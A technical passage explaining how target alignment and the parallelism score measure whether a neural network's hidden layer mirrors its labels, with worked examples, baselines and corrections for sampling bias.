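# Parallelism score and target alignment: measuring whether a hidden layer mirrors the structure of the labels

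## What it means for a hidden layer to mirror its labels

Target alignment and the parallelism score measure how closely the activity of a hidden layer, a layer between an artificial neural network's input and output, follows the labels, the answers the network learns to give. Target alignment is high when inputs with similar labels produce similar activity. The parallelism score is high when changing one property of the input, such as from circle to square, shifts the activity in the same direction regardless of the input's other properties. Neuroscientists first used the parallelism score on recordings of brain cells, and they still do.

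### The network and its hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer takes as input a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each hidden unit multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function φ. The output units then form weighted sums of the hidden activities. In symbols, the hidden activities are h = φ(Wx) and the output is Vh, where W holds the weights into the hidden layer and V holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output, called the readout. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels.

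Without the curve φ, the hidden layer could only rotate, stretch or flatten the arrangement of its inputs. The two curves that matter most here are ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1.

The vector h that an input produces is its representation. With three hidden units, h has three numbers, so it is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. With a hundred units, it is a point in a hundred-dimensional space, where distances and angles work the same way. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) describe brain activity the same way in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, where each axis is the firing rate of one neuron and each point is the average activity in one experimental condition.

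The geometry of a representation is the set of distances and angles among its points. Rotating all the points together does not change it. After a rotation, there may be no single unit that responds to shape alone, but a weighted sum of all the units gives the shape as easily as before. Examining units one at a time can therefore miss structure that is clear in the layer as a whole.

The same terms apply to deeper networks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) splits a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into representations, and a readout, which is the last linear step. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the representation can be the final hidden state at the last position of the text.

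### Conditions, labels and dichotomies

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses pictures of a square or a circle, in red or blue, as inputs, and this report uses the same example throughout. Each picture has a shape s, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and a color c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. These two binary variables are called latent because the network receives only the pixels, not the values of s and c. The four combinations of s and c are the conditions. Pictures within one condition can still differ, for example in position or random noise, so it helps to average their representations, which gives the condition mean.

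A dichotomy is a split of the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three dichotomies. One separates squares from circles, and another separates red from blue. The third separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) of shape and colour, and its value is the product s·c. The number of dichotomies grows fast with the number of conditions, and the eight conditions in the monkey experiment of Bernardi and colleagues allow 35.

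A dichotomy is trained if the network learned to output it, and untrained otherwise. Any dichotomy can be the label. Here the label is s, so the network has to tell squares from circles, and colour and the XOR are untrained.

A kernel puts a hidden layer of a hundred units and a label that is a single number into the same format, so that they can be compared. It is a table with one row and one column for every input. To compute each entry, one subtracts the average representation from the representations of two inputs, then takes their inner product by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The entry is large and positive when the two points lie in the same direction from the centre, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The table also determines every distance, since the squared distance between points i and j is K(i,i) + K(j,j) − 2K(i,j). It therefore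 fixes the arrangement of the points up to rotation and reflection, but does not record what each unit contributed.

Labels also have a kernel. For the label s, the entry is +1 for two pictures of the same shape and −1 for two pictures of different shapes. If the network had to report both shape and colour, the entry for two conditions would be 2 when they share both labels, 0 when they share one and −2 when they share neither. Target alignment measures the overlap between the label kernel and the hidden layer's kernel.

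### The geometry of the labels

Labels are points too, and their arrangement is usually very simple. One binary label puts every input on one of two points, however many inputs there are. Two binary labels give the four corners of a square, and three give the corners of a cube. The dimensionality of an arrangement is the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify all its points, which is one for two points and two for a square. Raw inputs tend to need far more. Four unrelated patterns take three dimensions, the most that four points can span, and each further unrelated pattern adds another.

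Labels are low-dimensional when there are few of them relative to the number of inputs, and their dimensionality grows as more are added. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks on 8 or 32 groups of inputs and varied the number of binary labels from one to one less than the number of groups. With the most labels, the labels can span as many dimensions as the groups do, and in that case a hidden layer that mirrored them would not be low-dimensional.

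With the single label s, a hidden layer that keeps only the structure of the labels sends all squares to one point and all circles to another, so no readout could recover colour. A hidden layer that keeps the arrangement of the inputs sends the four conditions to four separate points, so colour can still be recovered. Both layers allow a readout to tell squares from circles perfectly. The review *Representational geometry* makes the same argument about brain recordings. Two classes can be distinguishable under many different geometries, so a successful classifier does not show which geometry is present.

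Real networks come close to both extremes. Deep networks trained for a long time often end up with a last layer that carries little information besides the label, an effect called neural collapse. But a network can also do well on its task and still hold a great deal of information that the task doesn't require.

Brains can move from one extreme towards the other as they learn. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons in two macaques that were learning, from scratch, a rule in which the XOR of colour and shape predicted a reward, but neither feature alone did. At the start, a linear decoder (a weighted sum with a threshold) could read colour, shape and XOR from the neurons. By the last of four learning stages, it read colour and shape less well, but XOR as well as before.

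Neither extreme is better in general. According to Alleman and colleagues, representations that reduce to the labels are compact and help with generalisation, but they store memories inefficiently and may transfer badly to a task with different labels. Wójcik and colleagues describe the same tension for an animal early in learning, which has reason to represent all features separately because it does not yet know which ones will matter.

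### The running example

Four condition means are few enough to write down. In the running example they are

z = a·s·e1 + b·c·e2 + d·s·c·e3,

where e1, e2 and e3 are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of hidden activities, and a, b and d are numbers that set how strongly the layer carries shape, colour and their XOR. Every input sits exactly on its condition mean, with no spread within a condition.

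Yang and colleagues show that any four condition means, from any network, split in exactly one way into a common average, a part that changes sign with s, a part that changes sign with c, and a part that changes sign with s·c. The shape part, for example, is half the difference between the average of the two squares and the average of the two circles. The split always exists because there are four parts to fit four points. The formula in the running example also assumes that the three sign-changing parts are perpendicular to each other and that the common average is zero. In a real network the parts may not be perpendicular, and then the simple sums in later sections need extra terms.

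Going from circle to square moves the representation by 2(a·e1 + d·e3) in red and by 2(a·e1 − d·e3) in blue. The colour strength b cancels out of both steps, so the steps are the same when d is zero and depend on the colour otherwise. The parallelism score will detect this dependence.

This report uses three settings of (a, b, d) repeatedly. The table gives the coordinates of each condition mean along e1, e2 and e3.

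| Condition | s | c | (a,b,d) = (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Blue square | +1 | −1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Red circle | −1 | +1 | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

With (1,0,0), the red and blue squares fall on one point and the two circles on another. These two points have the same arrangement as the values of the label s.

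With (1,1,0) the four conditions are the corners of a flat square. Shape varies along one side and colour varies independently along the other. Two labels would have this arrangement, although the network learned only one. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) use the same picture of four coloured shapes on a square. They note that a linear decoder can separate the four by shape or by colour but not by XOR, since each XOR group occupies two diagonally opposite corners.

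With (1,1,1), two diagonally opposite corners of the square move up by one unit and the other two move down by one. This forms a regular tetrahedron, in which every condition is equally far from every other, and a linear decoder can now read all three dichotomies. Unrelated inputs should also form roughly this shape, because random patterns with many coordinates are all about equally far apart. Alleman and colleagues' basic task starts from four such patterns, so a hidden layer that preserved them faithfully would look like the tetrahedron. Smaller values of d give a slightly warped square.

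### Where the two measures come from

The two measures were developed separately, for purposes that had little to do with hidden layers. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues wanted a number that would show, before any training, how well a kernel suited the labels, so that they could choose kernels for classifiers such as the support vector machine. These classifiers work from a table of similarities between data points, and the kernel is the rule that fills in the table. The paper compares a kernel to an expert who judges whether two points belong to the same class. The ideal expert is right about every pair, so the ideal kernel is the product of the two labels, y(x)·y(z), which gives the table of +1 and −1 described above. Alignment measures how close a given kernel comes to this ideal. A later paper, *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered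 Alignment* (2012), replaced the measure with a centred version and called its resemblance to the original superficial.

The parallelism score comes from a study by Bernardi and colleagues of recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct response to each image depended on a context that switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and asked whether the neurons represented context in a form that carried over between situations. Ordinary decoding was little help because most of the 35 dichotomies were decodable in all three areas, so they used two stricter measures. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions it was not trained on, and the parallelism score needs no classifier.

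They also tried both measures on an artificial network with two hidden layers, trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were larger than 4. A decoder could read all 35 dichotomies from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, but the two dichotomies the network had learned to output had the highest parallelism scores.

In 2024, Alleman and colleagues used target alignment and the parallelism score together to study networks with one hidden layer. They found that tanh networks tend to take on the structure of the labels, while ReLU networks keep more of the structure of the inputs. Yang and colleagues later defined a score called abstraction, which equals the parallelism score when there are two latent variables, and measured it in a much larger network, Google's open language model Gemma 4. They connected it to the linear representation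 hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as consistent directions. Many methods for inspecting and steering language models rely on this hypothesis.

The scores might also be evidence of how a network works. Alleman and colleagues open their paper by saying that the geometry of learned representations "sheds light on their internal function". Some support comes from Fascianelli and colleagues, who studied two monkeys that performed a task equally well but had strikingly different geometries in prefrontal cortex. One monkey represented the shape of the cue in a form that generalised, and the other represented the rule. After seeing this difference, the researchers re-examined the monkeys' behaviour and found differences in reaction times that they had not known about.

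The running example suggests otherwise. A readout that takes the coordinate along e1 gives +1 for every square and −1 for every circle, whether the hidden layer is arranged as two points, a square or a tetrahedron. Three networks with these arrangements could therefore give identical answers to all four conditions and still get different scores. If "what the network computes" means which output it gives to which input, the question is whether we can learn anything about it from a high score that we can't already learn from the outputs.

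## Computing target alignment

Computing target alignment requires two tables with matching rows, one for each input. Table Z contains the hidden layer's activities, with one column per hidden unit, and table Y contains the labels, with one column per label.

1. Subtract from every column of Z and of Y its average over the inputs. This is centring.
2. Form the kernels K_Z = ZZᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ.
3. Multiply the two kernels entry by entry and add up the products. The sum equals Tr(K_Z K_Y), where the trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a square table.
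4. Divide by the sizes of the two kernels:

target alignment = Tr(K_Z K_Y) / √(Tr(K_Z K_Z) · Tr(K_Y K_Y))

Target alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two kernels when each is written out as one long list of numbers. Alleman and colleagues describe it as the correlation between the entries of the two kernels, which is equivalent because the entries of a centred kernel average to zero. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* proves that it always lies between 0 and 1, although cosines in general can be negative. It reaches 1 only when one kernel is a multiple of the other.

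The formula has several names. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare two layers, or two networks, under the name centred kernel alignment (CKA). Target alignment is CKA with the labels in place of the second layer. Statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) describes how separate fields kept rediscovering such measures without reading each other's work. Because the formula is the same, findings from statistics and neuroscience about CKA and the RV coefficient also apply to target alignment.

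### The covariance form

The same number comes from covariances between units and labels, with no kernel at all. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity Tr(ZZᵀYYᵀ) = ‖ZᵀY‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a table. With centred columns, each entry of ZᵀY is the covariance of one unit with one label, multiplied by a constant that later cancels. So

target alignment = ‖ZᵀY‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

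The score can't be negative because its numerator is a sum of squared covariances. It is zero only when every unit is uncorrelated with every label. With a single unit and a single label, the score is the square of their ordinary correlation.

This form is also cheaper when inputs outnumber units. For 10,000 inputs and 100 units, K_Z has 100 million entries and ZᵀZ has 10,000.

### The running example

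The four condition means of the running example have coordinates a·s, b·c and d·s·c. Over the four conditions, s, c and s·c are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The covariance of the label s with the three coordinates is therefore a, 0 and 0. The coordinates themselves have variances a², b² and d² and no covariance with each other. Putting these into the covariance form gives

target alignment = a² / √(a⁴ + b⁴ + d⁴).

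The two-point layer (1,0,0) scores 1, the square (1,1,0) scores 1/√2 = 0.707, and the tetrahedron (1,1,1) scores 1/√3 = 0.577.

The kernels give the same answer for the square. With the conditions in the order red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle, the first row of K_Z is 2, 0, 0, −2, and the first row of K_Y is 1, 1, −1, −1. The products of their corresponding entries add up to 4, and the other three rows also give 4 each, so the numerator is 16. The squared entries add up to 32 for K_Z and 16 for K_Y, so the target alignment is 16/√(32·16) = 0.707.

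Two related scores apply the same formula to the inputs. If K_X is the kernel of the centred inputs, input alignment compares K_Z with K_X, and input-output alignment compares K_X with K_Y. Input-output alignment depends only on the task, so it can be computed before training. To vary it, Alleman and colleagues fixed the labels, drew a random input kernel with exactly the alignment they wanted, and built input patterns from that kernel.

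If the four inputs are unrelated patterns, all equally far apart, K_X has the form of the tetrahedron's kernel, and input alignment is (a² + b² + d²)/√(3(a⁴ + b⁴ + d⁴)). The table also includes a task with two labels, shape and colour, for which target alignment is (a² + b²)/√(2(a⁴ + b⁴ + d⁴)).

| Hidden layer | Target alignment, label s | Target alignment, labels s and c | Input alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
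| Two points (1,0,0) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| Square (1,1,0) | 0.707 | 1 | 0.816 |
| Tetrahedron (1,1,1) | 0.577 | 0.816 | 1 |

The input-output alignment of the one-label task is 0.577, the same as the tetrahedron's target alignment, because a layer that copies its inputs has the same alignment with the labels as the inputs do. If the inputs were the corners of a square and the label were the XOR of their two coordinates, input-output alignment would be 0.

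### The score of a layer with no structure

The tetrahedron's points are all equally far apart, so no label fits it better than any other, but its target alignment is still 0.577. A score well above zero is therefore not evidence that a layer has taken on the structure of its labels.

The value for such a layer follows from the formula. Take P conditions that are all equally far from each other. Up to a scale factor, their centred kernel has 1 − 1/P on the diagonal and −1/P everywhere else. Multiplying this table by any centred kernel leaves that kernel unchanged, so the numerator is just Tr(K_Y). Now take k labels with values +1 and −1, each balanced (as many +1 as −1) and all uncorrelated with each other. Then:

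- Tr(K_Y) = kP, since each label adds 1 for each condition.
- Tr(K_Y K_Y) = kP², since each label adds P² and the cross terms vanish.
- Tr(K_Z K_Z) = P − 1, the number of dimensions that P equidistant points span.

The score is kP/√((P − 1)·kP²), which simplifies to √(k/(P − 1)).

| Conditions P | Labels k | Score with no structure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.816 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.378 |
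| 32 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.402 |

Raw scores from different tasks can't be compared without this baseline. A score of 0.5 is below the baseline with four conditions and one label, but above it with 32 conditions and five labels. An unstructured layer in the two-label task scores higher (0.816) than the square in the one-label task (0.707), even though the unstructured layer retains everything, including the XOR that the square has lost. When k reaches P − 1, the baseline is 1 because the labels are then equidistant.

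A layer can score below the baseline. For example, a layer that represents only colour has a score of 0 for the label s. The score before training can also differ from the baseline, because structured inputs can raise alignment with the labels before the network learns anything. An untrained copy of the network gives this starting score.

*The Confidence Score* (Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt, 2026) reports the same number for a classification example. Its kernel covers eight data points in two classes, with two pairs of points in each class. Points within a pair are similar, but points from different pairs are not similar at all, even if they share a class. A classifier built on this kernel labels every point correctly when that point is left out of training, but the centred alignment is only 0.577. The four pairs act as four equidistant conditions with one label, so this is the baseline for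 P = 4. As more pairs are added, accuracy stays perfect and alignment falls towards 0.

They see this as a fault in using alignment to predict accuracy. On 15 standard data sets, their score correlated more strongly with accuracy than centred alignment did. On a sonar data set, the kernel width with the highest alignment gave an accuracy of 0.707, while the best width gave 0.870. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* is more favourable to alignment. It reports correlations above 0.94 between centred alignment and performance on five data sets, and it proves that a good predictor always exists for a kernel with high alignment. Perfect accuracy with low alignment doesn't contradict that proof, which doesn't show that a good predictor needs high alignment. For a hidden layer, the "fault" is arguably what one wants to measure, because alignment is low when inputs with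 the same label are far apart, whether or not a readout can still classify them.

### Chance and shuffled labels

The baseline describes a layer with no structure. A layer may also have plenty of structure that has nothing to do with the labels, and its score by chance is then different. It depends on the effective dimension of each kernel, ν = Tr(K)²/Tr(K²), also called the participation ratio. The two-point layer has ν = 1, the square 2 and the tetrahedron 3. If the labels are unrelated to the layer, the expected score is

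√(ν_Z · ν_Y) / (P − 1).

Josse and Holmes give this as the average over all permutations of one table's rows. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, obtained the same value by averaging over random rotations of one arrangement of points relative to the other.

The formula is easy to check with four conditions. The square scores 0.707 if the label is shape, 0.707 if it is colour and 0 if it is XOR. The average is 0.471, which matches the formula's value of √2/3. For the tetrahedron, all three labels score 0.577. Bavaud proves that whenever the points are equidistant, the score has no variance and equals √(ν_Y/(P − 1)). With k balanced, uncorrelated labels, ν_Y is k, so the score equals the baseline.

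In a larger example with 32 conditions, five labels and a layer with an effective dimension of 15, the expected score for unrelated labels is 0.28, and Bavaud's variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.03. An observed score of 0.40 would equal the baseline for an unstructured layer but would still be four standard deviations above the expected score for this layer. Reporting both reference values avoids confusion between them.

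A permutation test does the same job without formulas. One shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Shuffling the labels of a thousand single pictures breaks up the conditions and pushes the expected score close to zero, so even the tetrahedron would look highly significant. Shuffling labels between whole conditions keeps each condition's pictures together and tests whether the score is higher for this label than for other ways of dividing the conditions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/3 with four conditions, which have three dichotomies, and about 0.03 with eight conditions, which have 35.

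### What changes the score and what does not

Rotating or reflecting the points, which includes reordering the units, does not change the kernel or the score. Multiplying all activities by the same number leaves the score unchanged because it scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Copying every unit doubles K_Z, so it has no effect on the score for the same reason. Adding a constant to a unit has no effect because centring removes it.

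Rescaling a single unit changes the score. Suppose one unit encodes shape and another encodes colour, both with strength 1, so the layer forms a square and scores 0.707. Doubling the colour unit's activity (b = 2) lowers the score to 1/√17 = 0.243. Halving it instead raises the score to 0.970. A readout can compensate by changing one weight, so the network's output need not change.

Dividing each unit by its standard deviation, a common preparation step, removes this dependence but makes the score depend on how the layer divides its information among units. For example, the layer with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 0.243 before standardising. If one unit carries shape and the other colour, standardising makes both strengths 1 and raises the score to 0.707. If both units carry an equal mixture of shape and colour, they already have the same variance, so the score stays at 0.243. These two layers differ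 only by a rotation, which does not change the ordinary score.

A measure could go further and ignore every invertible linear change of the layer. Kornblith and colleagues argue against this by proving that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs produce linearly independent activities, the measure gives the same value for every such layer. They also compared measures on ten networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with at most 10.6 per cent for canonical correlation analysis, a standard measure that ignores all invertible linear changes.

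### Condition means or single inputs

Outside the running example, representations vary within a condition, and the score depends on whether one averages them first.

Take the two-point layer with a = 1, spread over 100 units, and add independent noise with variance 0.1 to every unit. The variance along e1 is now 1.1, and in each of the other 99 directions it is 0.1. For a large sample of single inputs, the covariance form gives

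1 / √(1.1² + 99·0.1²) = 1/√2.2 = 0.67.

With condition means from many pictures, the score stays at 1. Fifty pictures per condition are already enough to keep it above 0.99.

This noise barely affects a readout along e1, which misclassifies fewer than one picture in a thousand if the noise is Gaussian. The score drops because noise adds up across the 99 other directions, although each has too little to matter alone. With 1,000 units and the same noise per unit, the score falls to 0.30, but the readout's error rate stays the same. Wide layers can therefore score lower than narrow ones on single inputs even when they separate the labels equally well.

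Target alignment computed from condition means measures how the conditions are arranged more cleanly than target alignment computed from single inputs, but it doesn't show how much the conditions overlap. Using means also gives each condition equal weight, whereas using single inputs gives more weight to conditions that occur more often. Either choice is defensible, but the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

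### Coding the labels

For a single yes-or-no label, coding the values as 0 and 1 or as ±1 makes no difference. Centring turns 0 and 1 into −½ and +½, which are half the ±1 values.

With several labels, the way they are coded affects the target alignment. Four conditions can have two binary labels, such as shape and colour, or one-hot labels, where each condition is its own class and has a 1 in that class's column and 0 in the others. The binary labels place the conditions at the corners of a square, while the one-hot labels form a tetrahedron because every class differs from every other by the same amount. A hidden layer that arranges the conditions in the same square scores 1 against the binary labels and 0.816 against the one-hot labels. Numbering the classes from 1 to 4 is usually worse because it places them on a line, which makes class 1 more similar to class 2 than to class 4.

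Unequal label scales also affect the score. If shape takes the values ±2 and colour ±1, shape has four times the weight in the label kernel, and the square's score falls from 1 to 0.857. The natural choice is the coding that the network learned to output.

### Forgetting to centre

Cristianini and colleagues' original measure omits the centring, which can make the score misleading. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* gives a small example in which points at −1 have the label −1, points at +1 have the label +1, and the kernel adds a constant 1 to every inner product. The positions match the labels exactly, and the centred score is 1 for any mix of the two classes. The uncentred score is 0.707 when the classes are balanced and rises to 0.91 when nine points in ten share a label, although the classes are equally well separated in both cases.

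In a hidden layer, the average activity across all inputs acts as the constant. ReLU units are especially likely to have a nonzero average because their activity is never negative. If the two-point layer has a common average of length m, perpendicular to e1, its uncentred score is 1/√(1 + m⁴), which is 0.707 for m = 1 and 0.243 for m = 2.

The same paper shows the effect on real data. In a task about splice sites in DNA, uncentred alignment had a correlation of −0.45 with accuracy, so kernels with higher alignment tended to be less accurate. With centring, the correlation was 0.95.

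Centring a kernel means subtracting the average representation from each representation, or equivalently subtracting each row's average and each column's average from the kernel and adding back the overall average. Subtracting only the overall average from every entry is not enough. Centring one of the two kernels gives the right numerator, but both must be centred for the denominator to be correct.

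### Directions with high variance

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the score in terms of the layer's principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which its points vary most, next most, and so on. For a single label, it becomes

Σ λᵢ cos²θᵢ / √(Σ λᵢ²),

where λᵢ is proportional to the variance along direction i, and θᵢ is the angle between the label and the pattern of activity along that direction, both taken as lists over the inputs. Directions with a large variance dominate both sums.

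In the running example, the score depends on how strong colour is relative to shape. If colour is three times as strong, with a = 1, b = 3 and d = 0, the score is 0.11, although a readout along e1 still recovers the shape perfectly. If colour is 0.3 times as strong, the score is 0.996, although another readout could still recover the colour of every picture. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence that the layer has discarded everything except the label. A few extreme inputs can also strongly affect the score because they add a lot of variance.

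Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, draw the same contrast with a related measure, which sums the squared overlaps of the label with the directions whose variance exceeds a threshold. Their example labels the same cloud of points in two ways, one splitting it along its long axis and the other along its short axis. A straight line separates the classes in both cases, but only the split along the long axis gives high alignment.

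Keeping the weighting is useful because the score then reflects how easily a readout could learn the label, as well as how the points are arranged. A readout needs large weights to use a direction with little variance, and gradient descent, the usual training method, takes longer to reach them. Imani and colleagues show that a linear readout learns faster when the label lies along directions with high variance.

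### Too few inputs

A small sample of inputs inflates the alignment score. Each diagonal entry of a centred kernel is a point's squared distance from the centre. These distances are positive in both kernels, so every input adds a positive product to the numerator even if the representations are unrelated to the labels. The off-diagonal entries outweigh these products only when there are many inputs.

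If a wide layer contains only noise and the network has one balanced label, the expected score for n inputs is close to 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten inputs and 0.14 for fifty. More inputs reduce this error. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* proves that the gap between the score in a sample of n inputs and the score in the whole population is at most of order 1/√n.

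Input alignment is far more vulnerable, because pixels, unlike labels, are numerous. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, quote the value for two unrelated tables of random numbers with P rows and with Q₁ and Q₂ columns:

1 / √((1 + P/Q₁)(1 + P/Q₂)).

With 100 pictures of 1,000 pixels and 1,000 hidden units, this is 0.91, so a layer of pure noise would seem to preserve its inputs almost perfectly.

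Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this bias in real data. They computed CKA between brain scans of people looking at 720 images and the layers of two image-recognition networks, then shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling hardly lowered ordinary CKA, but a corrected version dropped to zero. With the scans in the right order, corrected CKA was positive only in some brain areas.

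To correct the bias, one starts from the uncentred kernel of n inputs and sets its diagonal to zero. One then subtracts from each off-diagonal entry its row sum and its column sum, each divided by n − 2, and adds the total of all entries divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). The diagonal stays at zero. Applying the usual CKA ratio to two kernels corrected this way gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1.

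Researchers still need this correction for language models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to representations averaged over tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, raised ordinary CKA, as did shuffling the inputs. Noise had the opposite effect on the two-point layer above, but for the same reason. Noise makes all points more nearly equidistant, which makes a layer more similar to another high-dimensional representation and less similar to a single label.

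The baseline is still needed after the correction, because the correction estimates the score that an unlimited supply of inputs would give, and for many pictures from four equidistant conditions that score is still 0.577. Applying the correction to the four condition means gives 1 for the two points, 0.5 for the square, and zero divided by zero for the tetrahedron. The correction treats the four means as a random sample from many more conditions, but they are the complete set. Debiased CKA suits single inputs, and the ordinary formula with its baseline suits a complete set of condition means.

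### Too few units

Recording only some of the units distorts the score the other way. This rarely matters for an artificial network, where every unit is available, but neuroscientists record a small fraction of the cells in a brain area. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA then comes out too low on average. If the full population has effective dimension γ and the recording covers Q of its cells, the score shrinks by a factor of about

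1 / √(1 + (γ − 1)/Q).

Recording only some of a population's cells multiplies the alignment score by a factor less than one. A comparison between two recordings has one such factor for each recording, but target alignment has only one because the labels have no missing columns. Fifty cells from a population with an effective dimension of 50 would give about 71 per cent of the true score. The loss is greatest for high-dimensional representations, so a difference in score between brain areas can reflect their dimensions rather than their alignment with the labels.

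The remedy is to leave out every term in which the same cell appears twice, as the earlier correction does for terms with the same input twice. Chun and colleagues tested this on recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys. They split the electrodes within one area into two groups, which should have an alignment of 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA both fell well short of 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimate stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) also found, in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, that small samples of neurons lower CKA. They propose a different correction, which first removes the effect of sampling noise on the principal directions.

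## Computing the parallelism score

Target alignment compares the whole arrangement of representations with the labels, while the parallelism score (PS) is about one variable at a time. For k binary variables, and so 2^k conditions, the steps are:

1. Compute the condition means.
2. Choose the variable of interest, such as shape, and fix the others at one combination of values, such as red.
3. Subtract the condition mean at −1 (red circle) from the condition mean at +1 (red square). The difference is the coding direction.
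4. Divide the coding direction by its length, which leaves a unit vector v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every combination of the other variables. This gives m = 2^(k−1) unit vectors.
6. Take the inner product of each pair of unit vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and average over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

Two variables give two coding directions and a single cosine. Three variables give four coding directions and six cosines.

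Yang and colleagues use the example of gender in word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" should be nearly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Each step changes gender, the variable of interest, and holds royalty fixed.

The procedure uses only condition means, although the idea came from classifiers. A linear classifier that separates red squares from red circles has a weight vector perpendicular to its boundary. Bernardi and colleagues point out that this vector is parallel to the line joining the two means if the noise around both is equally large in all directions. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore gives the same direction with very little computation. If the noise is elongated, the classifier's weight vector can tilt away from this line, and the PS doesn't capture that tilt.

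### The running example

The coding directions of shape in the running example, 2(a·e1 + d·e3) in red and 2(a·e1 − d·e3) in blue, have an inner product of 4(a² − d²), and each has length 2√(a² + d²). So

PS of shape = (a² − d²)/(a² + d²).

The score is 1 for the two-point layer (1,0,0) and the square (1,1,0), and 0 for the tetrahedron (1,1,1). Warping the square slightly, with d = 0.2, lowers the score to 0.92, and d = 0.5 lowers it to 0.6. The score is negative when d exceeds a, which means the XOR of shape and colour is stronger than shape.

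The square's PS doesn't depend on the colour strength b, so it stays at 1 when colour is three times as strong as shape, although the same change lowered the target alignment to 0.11. Centring is also unnecessary because the common average cancels in the subtraction.

Yang and colleagues write the same formula as (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = d²/a². They call the shape part the signal and the XOR part the noise, because in their model only the XOR part can lower the score.

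In a real network the shape part A and the XOR part D may not be perpendicular. The cosine is then

(|A|² − |D|²) / √((|A|² + |D|²)² − 4(A·D)²).

The sign still depends only on which part is longer. Any overlap between A and D makes the denominator smaller, which moves the score away from zero.

### Direction without length

Step 4 removes the length of each coding direction, so a high PS doesn't mean that the lengths are equal. For example, if the red square and red circle are at (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, 1), and the blue square and blue circle are at (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, −1), the four points form a trapezoid. Going from circle to square moves the representation three times as far in red as in blue, but in the same direction, so the PS of shape is 1. The distortion lowers the PS of colour instead, to 0.6. Bernardi and colleagues give the trapezoid as a reason to look at the scores of several variables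 together.

If a variable has no effect, as with colour in the two-point layer, its coding directions have length zero and the PS is undefined. In a real layer the lengths are rarely exactly zero, but even tiny coding directions can be perfectly parallel. With b = 0.001 and d = 0, the PS of colour is 1, even though noise would hide the colour signal in practice. It therefore helps to report the lengths of the coding directions, or to check that a decoder can read the variable.

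Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, ran this check on brain scans. The regions with a significant PS for a rule were a subset of those from which an ordinary decoder could identify that rule.

### The range of the score

The highest possible PS is 1, which requires every coding direction to be a positive multiple of every other. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier theoretical work used this condition to define a linear representation of a concept. Two coding directions with a cosine of −1 don't satisfy it. They lie on the same line but point in opposite directions, so the step from circle to square in red points the same way as the step from square to circle in blue.

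The lowest possible value depends on the number of coding directions. Adding up all m unit vectors and squaring the length of the sum gives

|v₁ + … + v_m|² = m + m(m − 1)·PS.

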